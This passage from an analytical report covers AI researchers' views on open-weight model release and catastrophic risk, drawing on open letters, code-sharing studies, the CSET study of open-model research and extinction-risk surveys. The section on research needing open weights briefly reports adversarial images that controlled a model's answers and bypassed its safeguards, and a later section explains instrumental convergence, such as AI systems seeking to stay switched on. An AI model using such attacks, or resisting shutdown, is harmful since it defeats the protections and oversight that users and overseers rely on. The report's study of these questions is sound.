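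Signing the letter did not commit anyone to publish anything. The letter asks the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also asks policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. A company can want all of this and still keep its best model closed, as OpenAI does. Meta was among the first 25 signatories, three months after releasing Muse Spark only as a service.

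Many signatories are customers for AI more than developers of it. DoorDash, Uber, Pinterest and Comcast signed, as did several investment firms. The August list includes EleutherAI but not the Allen Institute for AI, any university, Z.ai, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek. Their absence does not imply opposition. The Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models but had little reason to sign a letter about American leadership. A university may avoid an official position on a question that divides its staff.

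An organisation's signature is also weak evidence of its researchers' views, because executives usually decide whether to sign. Suppose a large company has 1,000 researchers, 600 of whom would prefer to keep frontier weights private, and 20 start-ups have five researchers each, all in favour of publishing. If all 21 organisations sign, the letter looks unanimous, but only 500 of the 1,100 researchers agree with it. Likewise, Anthropic's refusal to sign does not show that its staff oppose open weights.

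Researchers at these companies can take a public position as individuals when an organiser invites them to. Willison reports that four days after the letter on open weights, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a different letter in their own names, about the pace of AI development. No comparable list of employees exists for or against open weights.

### Letters from academics

No known letter from 2025 or 2026 shows academics as a group taking a side on open weights. The nearest equivalent is Mozilla's undated *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. Nearly all of its 30 signers are economists, though one exception is Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. The signers urge governments and companies to promote open-source AI because they expect it to increase competition and growth. On misuse, they say only that there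 is "vigorous debate" about whether wider access creates new risks. Economists have relevant expertise on competition and growth, but their agreement doesn't show what AI researchers think about misuse.

Adding up signatures from different letters would count some people more than once. Karim Lakhani of Harvard and Andrea Renda, a policy scholar, signed both this statement and the Joint Statement of 2023.

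The ATOM Project, a campaign for the United States to build more open models, accepts individual signatures. Its supporters include Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Jeremy Howard, who in 2019 could not decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-2. The campaign bases its case partly on rivalry with China, where it counts at least five laboratories whose open models match or beat the best American open model. An American researcher might sign out of concern about that gap without having a settled view on whether the most capable models should be open.

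### How often researchers publish their code

Researchers' publishing practices are a more direct sign of their commitment to openness than signatures on letters, and they involve far more researchers. The longest record covers code. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked its judgements against hand-annotated papers. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with both open code and data rose from 11% to 64%.

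Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, looked at accepted papers from a partly different set of conferences and found that code sharing rose for several years, then fell at all five venues in 2025. At CVPR and ICLR, the decline had begun in 2023. Part of the 2025 drop may be due to late posting, since authors often share their code late and the team gathered data in January 2026, soon after the last 2025 conference, but this would not explain the earlier declines at CVPR and ICLR.

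The two teams also disagree about the level, and *Paper2Code* (2025) gives a third and much lower figure. Most of the difference probably comes from what each of them counted:

| Study | Papers | What counted as sharing code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | Papers with experiments at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS, 2024 | The text of the paper mentions a link to code | 69% |
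| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Accepted papers at CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | Code for training or running the model is publicly available | 40–50%, depending on the venue |
| *Paper2Code* | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 | The abstract contains a link to GitHub, a site for hosting code | 19.5% |

The lowest figure is certainly too low, since many authors put the link elsewhere in the paper. The highest is probably too high, because a link can lead to an empty page. Hicsonmez and colleagues easily found pages that had displayed "code coming soon" for more than a year.

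Coakley and colleagues found that sharing was already increasing before conferences introduced checklists that ask authors about it, and that the checklists did not speed it up. Formal requirements were therefore probably not the main cause of the long rise. This is consistent with researchers coming to value openness, but they also have selfish reasons to share. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average, though they caution that the code may not be the cause.

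### How often they publish weights

Publishing a trained model is a separate decision from publishing code, and fewer studies have counted how often researchers do it. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public weights also fell recently, though less sharply than the share with code. Reviews of two specialised fields give percentages.

In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 on models that learn from satellite images and similar data. These models are meant for other people to reuse in tasks such as mapping floods or monitoring crops, but 39% of the papers came without weights. About half of those came with code, but anyone who wanted the model would have had to train it again.

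Sharing weights was much rarer in research on AI for programming. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) covered 146 papers, of which 65 (45%) shared code and only 15 (10%) shared weights. The second figure is low partly because some of the models were old and simple enough for others to retrain. Some papers may also have had no new model to share.

These numbers fit the 2019 survey, in which far fewer researchers insisted on sharing a trained model than on describing their methods. They also suggest that fear of misuse is often not the reason for withholding a model, since few people expect one that maps crops to cause a catastrophe. Corley and colleagues blame a lack of shared standards and admit that they have contributed to the problem. If they are right, a researcher can favour open release in principle and still not get round to it.

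### Research that needs open weights

Many researchers depend on weights that others have published, whether or not they publish their own models. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for CSET, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied how researchers use these weights. They chose eight families of open models for their popularity and performance, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and searched for papers that named one in the title or abstract. They read up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family and kept those that used the model in a way that required its weights. This left 258 of the 557 papers, or 242 of 516 without duplicates.

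The team then sorted the uses into seven kinds. One paper could have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt the model to a task or subject | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examination | Study its weights and internal processes | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compression | Make it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | No |
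| Modification | Change it in other ways, for example to alter its behaviour | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Extend its general knowledge with a large body of new text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models, or connect a text model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how it runs on different machines | 1% | No |

For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers on closed models and found 137 that used them. In nearly all of these, the researchers only prompted the model, sending it inputs and studying the outputs. The initial sample contained no fine-tuning of a closed model, so the team searched for examples and found eight papers.

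Individual cases show why prompting is not enough. A group at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of them outperformed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Another team used its access to a model's internals to craft images that controlled the model's answers more than 80% of the time. One kind of image bypassed the model's safeguards. The second study supports openness but also shows its risk, since an attacker with the weights could do the same.

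The study is much better evidence of what weights make possible than of how common such research is. Miller and colleagues required papers to name a model in the title or abstract, and left out those that only prompted an open model. The 47% of papers that passed their filter is therefore not an estimate for AI research in general.

Nearly 90% of the 258 papers had an author at an academic institution, about half had one at a company, and about 35% had both. Miller and colleagues think academics are so prominent mainly because they publish more. Still, the large share of papers with a company author shows that companies rely on open weights too.

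### The compute divide

The gap in computing power between the largest AI companies and everyone else, often called the compute divide, gives researchers a practical reason to use other people's models. To match the 3.3 million processor hours that Meta spent on Llama 2, a university group with eight graphics processors running day and night would have needed

3,300,000 / (8 × 24 × 365) ≈ 47 years.

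Using the finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Most of the models in the CSET study have between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs two processors, or one if researchers compress it. Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model, but researchers usually limit the extra memory by updating only some of the parameters.

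The divide also affects what researchers choose to study. Continued pretraining appeared in only about 8% of the papers, and Miller and colleagues suspect this is because it takes more data and computing than many researchers have. Open weights narrow the gap but do not close it, because a group that can adapt Llama still cannot test what would have happened if Meta had trained it on different data.

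### What companies let their researchers publish

Published papers can make industry look more open than it is. Coakley and colleagues compared papers written only by academics with papers that had at least one industry author. They did this for seven kinds of documentation, including code and data, at each conference in each year, which gave 378 comparisons. Industry papers did better in 200, academic papers did better in 177, and one was a tie. A gap that small could easily be chance, so the team found no systematic difference overall.

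Academic papers were better documented until 2017, but industry papers have been ahead more often since 2018, a change the total does not show. The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

Coakley and colleagues suggest that the two changes may be connected. As AI became more profitable, companies may have stopped publishing the work closest to their products, and the papers they still publish may be essentially academic research by people with academic habits. If so, industry papers became more open because companies withheld the others. The data can't confirm this because the study covers only published papers. Industry's share of papers could also have shrunk because universities expanded faster, as the total output of these conferences grew tenfold in the decade.

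Companies can also publish a model without publishing the research behind it. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a compromise that reviewers usually accept, in which a company releases the weights and the code to run the model but keeps the training code private. Those in the group who work at the French company Valeo.ai presumably know the practice first-hand.

A company's practice can also differ from one model to the next, as Meta's did with Llama and Muse Spark. In 2024, NTIA listed Meta, Google and Microsoft among the developers that published weights, though not always for their most advanced models. Meta's researchers are unlikely to have changed their minds about openness each time the company made a different decision about release.

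### Conviction or necessity

Researchers use open models heavily. They may do so because they value openness, or because they cannot afford to train their own models and cannot look inside closed ones.

The researchers' need for model weights explains the CSET findings well. The team deliberately selected work that requires weights, so most of these researchers had no closed alternative. They also did not need to care much about openness in the strict sense, since none of the eight model families came with public training data. Some might have used a closed model if its developer had offered enough access.

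Research that could use either an open or a closed model would be a better test. If researchers who only want to prompt a model often chose an open one, even though the best closed services are more convenient and perform better, that would suggest they valued something about openness. They might still be choosing it for the lower price, or for the assurance that nobody will withdraw the model before others can repeat the experiment. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted open models, so their study can't be used to make this comparison.

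What researchers release is stronger evidence that they believe in openness. Preparing code for strangers takes time, and many researchers began doing it before any conference checklist covered it. Yet researchers often leave model weights unpublished, even when the model is harmless and meant for reuse. This looks more like a general preference for sharing, which researchers set aside fairly easily when it is inconvenient, than a firm principle.

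Both readings can also be true of the same person. Someone whose work depends on open weights has good reason to oppose a ban on them, and may come to support openness more generally. But their work may not require the weights of frontier models. In the CSET sample, 49 papers needed the weights of GPT-2, nearly as many as needed those of Llama 3. One was a 2021 Stanford paper that introduced a more efficient way to adapt a model and has since gathered more than 4,000 citations. GPT-3 was already a year old by then, but its weights were private. The Stanford team was able to do its work without them, and its use of GPT-2 doesn't show whether it thought OpenAI should have released GPT-3's weights.

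## How academic and industry researchers differ on catastrophic risk

Surveys have asked researchers directly how dangerous they think AI could become, which can't be inferred from the models they download or the code they publish. People make opposite claims about the answers. Some say company researchers worry more than academics because they see the newest systems first. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, made a version of this claim when he resigned in September 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Others say company researchers worry less because they earn their living by making AI more capable.

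Only one large survey has a known comparison of the two groups on extinction, and it found almost no difference.

### The one direct comparison

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the October 2023 survey and appeared in a journal in 2025. The team invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with a working address, 2,778 (15%) responded.

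Each respondent got one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome as a result of people being unable to control advanced AI. The third repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years.

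| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control over AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second result looks odd because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, which includes it. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine. The medians also make the difference look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. The share who gave 10% or more was only four percentage points higher for the second question than for the first, which could be chance with groups of this size.

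All respondents also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Grace and colleagues give the median answers by employer:

| Outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
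| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

The median answer to the questions about extinction was again 5% for both groups. Company researchers thought good outcomes slightly more likely than academics did, but gave the worst outcome the same probability.

The equal medians count against both claims, but less strongly than they seem to, because two groups can have the same median and still differ widely. For example, if 20% of academics and 49% of company researchers gave extinction a probability of 10% or more, both groups could still have a median of 5%. The paper reports only medians for the two groups, so readers cannot rule out such a difference.

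"Industry" is also a broad label that can cover people who improve product recommendations for a shop as well as people who train frontier models. Coxon was talking about the second group, and a few hundred people with unusual views would hardly change the median for industry as a whole.

Industry researchers were also less likely to take part. Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as common among the respondents. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, for example, about 18% of respondents did. This would barely affect the overall median if the industry researchers who responded think like those who did not, but the survey can't show whether they do.

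### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' previous round had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers (10%) and kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

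The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, well above the median because a minority gave very high answers. Across all three wordings, 26% of respondents put the probability at 25% or more. Portfolio does not report a split by employer.

A doubled median sounds dramatic, but most of the jump comes from round numbers again. In 2023 the share of people who gave at least 10%, across the three wordings, was

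(0.47 × 1,321 + 0.51 × 661 + 0.41 × 655) / 2,637 ≈ 46.5%.

In December 2024 it was 51%. The shift of four or five percentage points is small, though probably more than chance. The response rate had also fallen from 15% to 10%, so the mix of people who answered may have changed.

This round is weak evidence about frontier companies in particular. According to the paper, researchers at those companies are probably under-represented because the companies have been publishing less at the six venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and every respondent had replied long before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

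### Surveys that measured something else

People arguing about who worries more also cite several other surveys, but the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Grace and colleagues summarise a survey of language-processing researchers by Michael and colleagues, and a survey of computer science professors by the polling company Generation Lab. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, summarise a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and another by Bao and colleagues. Portfolio reports a result from the Pew Research Center's survey of AI experts.

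| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 authors from language-processing conferences | Is it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| Generation Lab, 2023 | 216 computer science professors | Are you optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end"? | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
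| AAAI, 2025 | 475 members | Which matters more, an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence? | 77% chose the balance |
| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | How large are AI's risks and benefits? | 40.9% saw both as high |
| Pew, 2025 | 1,013 experts | What effect will AI have on the United States over the next 20 years? | 56% expected a positive one |

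None of the three summaries includes a split by employer on catastrophic risk.

The 2022 survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it ran before ChatGPT appeared and only 5% of its target group took part. Its 36% is hard to compare with AI Impacts' seemingly higher results because the survey asked whether a catastrophe was plausible, and a person who puts the chance at 2% could answer either way. The question also covered only catastrophes this century that result from decisions made by AI, which excludes a person using AI to design a weapon.

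The survey of professors covers only academics, most of whom were optimistic. Many researchers expect good outcomes while still taking the worst ones seriously. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, a similar share, 68%, thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% probability to something as bad as extinction. The largest group in Bao and colleagues' study also saw both high risks and high benefits.

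In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths and financial losses above $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel from academia, industry, government and civil society, and the main results combine all four groups.

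### Why so few name extinction first

The 2024 UCL survey is the best evidence for the view that AI researchers seldom think about extinction. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or roughly 126 people. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

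No worry came close to a majority, so even the most common one would look small if quoted alone. Some fears related to existential risk were also counted under other categories. Adding "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, because some answers may be counted more than once. Some people in the "malicious use" category may have been thinking of engineered viruses.

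Naming a greatest worry is different from estimating a probability. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity and be certain that it is already spreading false information. If she can name only one worry, she may well choose false information, because it is happening now and she thinks extinction probably never will. She would then be among the 97% in the UCL survey and at the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

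Respondents to AI Impacts' survey show the same pattern. In December 2024, half of them gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. Yet when they rated possible scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios in which powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

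The two surveys are therefore compatible, but UCL's respondents might not have put the risk at 5% or 10%. Nobody asked them for a probability, and they included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people deploy it. That seems a fair description of what researchers think about most of the time, but a question about their single greatest worry can't show that most of them consider extinction impossible.

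### What people in firms think of the public's fears

O'Donovan and colleagues expected people's worries to depend on where they worked, because firms and universities have different incentives. People in firms were more likely than those at universities and research organisations to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%), and somewhat more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Hardly any mentioned environmental harm, compared with 2% of people at universities and research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues report no sector difference for existential risk.

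The first of these results fits the claim that company researchers worry less, but it concerns their view of other people's fears. An engineer at a frontier company who thinks the public worries too much about data centres' water use and too little about losing control of AI would probably agree with the statement. Researchers at firms and universities gave similar answers when asked whether most people understand AI's potential risks.

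Researchers can also think the public's fears about AI are misguided while having serious fears of their own. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of the 671 respondents asked thought that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% of respondents in the same survey gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The sector difference that UCL found is real, but it is therefore a poor guide to how likely either group thinks a catastrophe is.

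### The dispute over AI Impacts' method

AI Impacts' survey is the only one known to split answers by employer, so the soundness of its method matters. O'Donovan and colleagues think it is "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They say it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a single number hides how unsure people are and leaves no room for other ideas about what the main risks might be. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

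The survey's funding gives critics another reason for suspicion. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders. Both are known for supporting work on extreme risks from AI, so a survey that found no concern about such risks would have been less useful to them.

These interests could bias the results through the choice of people or the questions. To reduce the first risk, Grace and colleagues paid participants $50, or made an equivalent donation, to attract people with no special interest in the subject, and their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, so committed campaigners cannot have made up much of the sample. However, the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, and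 anyone who followed the link could have guessed what the new survey would ask about.

The questions are harder to defend, because asking people for the probability of extinction suggests the idea to many who would never have raised it. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw example odds for rare events gave estimates roughly a million times lower than those who did not. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers might be affected similarly, though they think technical training may protect against it.

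Other forecasters have also given lower figures. In a 2022 exercise by Karger and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. These figures may be lower than AI Impacts' partly because the forecasters estimated the risk of extinction alone, while AI Impacts' questions also counted permanent disempowerment.

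Katja Grace has replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to some of the criticism. She points out that everyone who completed the survey answered two of its four questions about outcomes like extinction. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three of these questions and 10% for the other. She concludes that the finding does not depend on one peculiar wording. She also notes that anyone who sees a 5% chance within 100 years presumably sees at least a 5% chance over all time.

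This is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts happened to pick a leading question. It does not really deal with O'Donovan and colleagues' broader objection, because all four questions mention extinction and ask for a percentage. Someone who had never thought about the matter would probably still write down a small round number, and 5% is an obvious choice. The best check would be to give half the sample the example odds that Karger and colleagues used.

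The objection to the funding looks like the weaker part of the criticism. The funding is a reason to examine the work closely, which outsiders can do because Grace and colleagues preregistered their analysis and published the questions and anonymised data.

The dispute also matters less for the comparison between academic and company researchers than for estimates of the size of the risk. If the questions raise everyone's answers, the comparison is still fair unless they influence one group more than the other. Nothing published so far suggests that they do.

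### Familiarity with the arguments

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined whether experts disagree because of differences in what they know about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and the other saw it as an agent that could become uncontrollable.

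Seventy-eight percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This central idea in AI safety is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. The experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with concepts like this.

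The survey had 111 respondents, so the margin of error on these percentages is about eight points even if the sample was random. The link between familiarity and concern is more interesting, but it could have two explanations, since learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may go and read about them. A sceptic could add that believers often know more about a subject than other people do, even when their beliefs are false.

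AI Impacts found a similar link in 2023. People who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for people who had thought about it little. The broader question about long-run outcomes showed no such gap, with both groups giving the worst outcome a median of 5%. Even so, the gap on extinction is larger than any found between academia and industry. A professor who studies AI safety may therefore have more in common with a company's safety team than with other professors.

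### Alarm inside the companies

Surveys of published authors reach few people at frontier companies, but some current and former staff have given their own estimates of catastrophic risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from around the time of Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

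These estimates cannot be averaged, since one covers ten years, another has no time limit and a third depends on what governments do. They also come from people who chose to speak. Irving gave his to Palisade Research, a non-profit that has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented, according to Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that the group is not representative.

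The interviews suggest that any difference in concern between academic and industry researchers would be hard to interpret, partly because concern may affect where they work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. If some worried researchers join companies to work on safety and others leave in protest, a survey that found more fear in companies would not show that seeing the newest models had caused it.

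Some well-known academics are just as alarmed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who divided much of his career between the University of Toronto and Google, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. His figure is close to Hubinger's for the same period.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter on the pace of AI development, launched with signatures from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. This is good evidence that concern inside the industry goes well beyond a few people who have resigned or given interviews. The signatories may also have taken some professional risk by using their names, since the letter concerned their employers' main business.

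The letter's 1,324 signatures don't show what share of researchers fear a catastrophe. The signers would be 13% of staff if the companies involved employed 10,000 people between them, and about 3% if they employed 40,000, but staff include lawyers and salespeople. Some researchers may fear a catastrophe but not have signed because they think slowing down would only help a less careful competitor. Others may have signed because they worry about jobs or a race with China, while giving extinction a very low probability. As with any open letter, the number who declined to sign is unknown.

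Researchers' views on pace are a poor guide to their views on risk. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower and faster progress each got 34%, and 29% preferred the current speed, although half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* can't show whether people inside the companies are more or less inclined to slow down than the researchers in either survey.

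## Whether beliefs about risk predict views on release

It seems natural to assume that researchers who fear an AI catastrophe want developers to keep weights private. But the fear alone does not lead to that conclusion. The full argument has two further premises:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Publishing weights makes a catastrophe more likely.
3. Society can trust the few organisations that would hold closed models.
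4. Developers should therefore keep the weights of the most capable models private.

A researcher who fears catastrophe but rejects either of the middle steps has no reason from this argument to oppose open release. Someone who doesn't fear catastrophe may still want restrictions for other reasons.

### Does release add to the danger?

One researcher might think AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe whether or not developers publish their weights. Another might put the chance at 2% if they publish and 1% if they don't. The first is far more worried, but only the second's estimates give a reason to restrict release. Surveys about extinction measure how much overall risk researchers see, which is weak evidence of how much they think release changes it.

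The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus that assessments should focus on this difference, the marginal risk. The difference can be negative, and it depends on which catastrophe a person has in mind.

Open release matters most if the risk people fear is an amateur with a biological weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of models that can create weapons of mass destruction. It accepts that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, but opposes a commitment to publish them regardless of the risks. One reason it gives is that people can improve a model after release, so earlier tests may understate what the model will eventually be able to do.

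Release policy matters much less to someone who mainly fears a hostile government. In the July 2026 post from Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Those weights would stay secret whatever the policy on open release. He called misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks his secondary concern.

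Open release could raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI. Anyone with the weights can run a model without safeguards, but a company could also lose control of a closed model, as OpenAI briefly did in the Hugging Face break-in. Yoshua Bengio says in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that open-weight models speed up safety research and that his group uses the leading ones. Two people who are equally worried about losing control could therefore reasonably disagree about release.

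### Can society trust the few who would hold the weights?

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that an organisation could strongly shape advanced AI, and to say how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

| Organisation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | 2.1 |
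| European Union | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 1.4 |
| DeepMind | 1.4 |
| Google | 1.4 |
| US government | 0.9 |
| Facebook | 0.6 |

The companies that now sell access to leading closed models scored about halfway between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount", which is lukewarm support for leaving such models under their control. The figures are also seven years old and predate Anthropic. Facebook, the American company with the lowest score, later became Meta and published the Llama models, so people may distrust a company without distrusting the models it releases.

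Some researchers also worried more about concentrated power than about existential risk. In the UCL survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.9% of answers about the single greatest worry concerned control of AI by a few dominant actors, compared with 3.4% for existential risk. Both shares are small, and the gap may be due to chance.

But researchers who distrust companies need not favour open release. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Bengio wanted a public agency to oversee high-stakes decisions about AI, because private actors could not be left to make them alone. A researcher who agrees with him could support closed weights under public supervision. In 2019, the average respondent trusted the US government even less than companies, and people who share that view will find this option less appealing.

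### Four combinations of views

If concern about risk and views on release are separate questions, four combinations are possible. The table sorts statements rather than people, because Bengio has made points on both sides.

| | For open release | For restriction |
|---|---|---|
| **High concern about catastrophe** | Bengio: open weights help safety research and share power | Bengio: nobody can keep bad actors from using a dangerous open model. Geoffrey Hinton: ban the open-sourcing of big models. Amodei: test all sufficiently capable models before release |
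| **Low concern about catastrophe** | Yann LeCun: the dangers are "very widely overstated". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: panic about open release is unwarranted | No clear example among well-known AI researchers |

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects nearly every step of the argument for restriction. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he dismissed fears about cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons, and compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century. He was more afraid that a handful of American and Chinese companies would come to control nearly all the information people receive. He also said human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years. At a trade fair in Paris, he said he supported safety but opposed "blocking the spread of knowledge",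 according to TechCentral.ie.

LeCun disagrees with so much of the argument that his example can't show which disagreement leads him to support open release. He distrusts the companies that would control closed models, so he might still support open release if he thought catastrophe likely. He also has a stake in the issue because he helped start Project Tapestry, in which partners around the world would train a shared open model without handing over their data.

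Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on evidence. They said in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) that they had found very little evidence that open language models help bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools do. They cited a RAND study in which people with language models did no better at planning a biological attack than people with only the internet. They thought the concentration of power in a few technology companies was perhaps the biggest danger. Their evidence comes from models much weaker than those of 2026, and they said the risks needed regular re-evaluation.

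The same article comes close to the position in the empty cell. Like the longer paper by Kapoor and colleagues, it treats fake sexual images of real people as an exception. When people used a closed Microsoft model to make such images of the singer Taylor Swift, the company quickly fixed the problem, which would be impossible with an open model. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour acting against the platforms that distribute the images over restricting release, because image generators have become so cheap that too many people could misuse them. A critic who saw the same harm but thought release easier to control than distribution would belong in the empty cell, even without believing in extinction risk.

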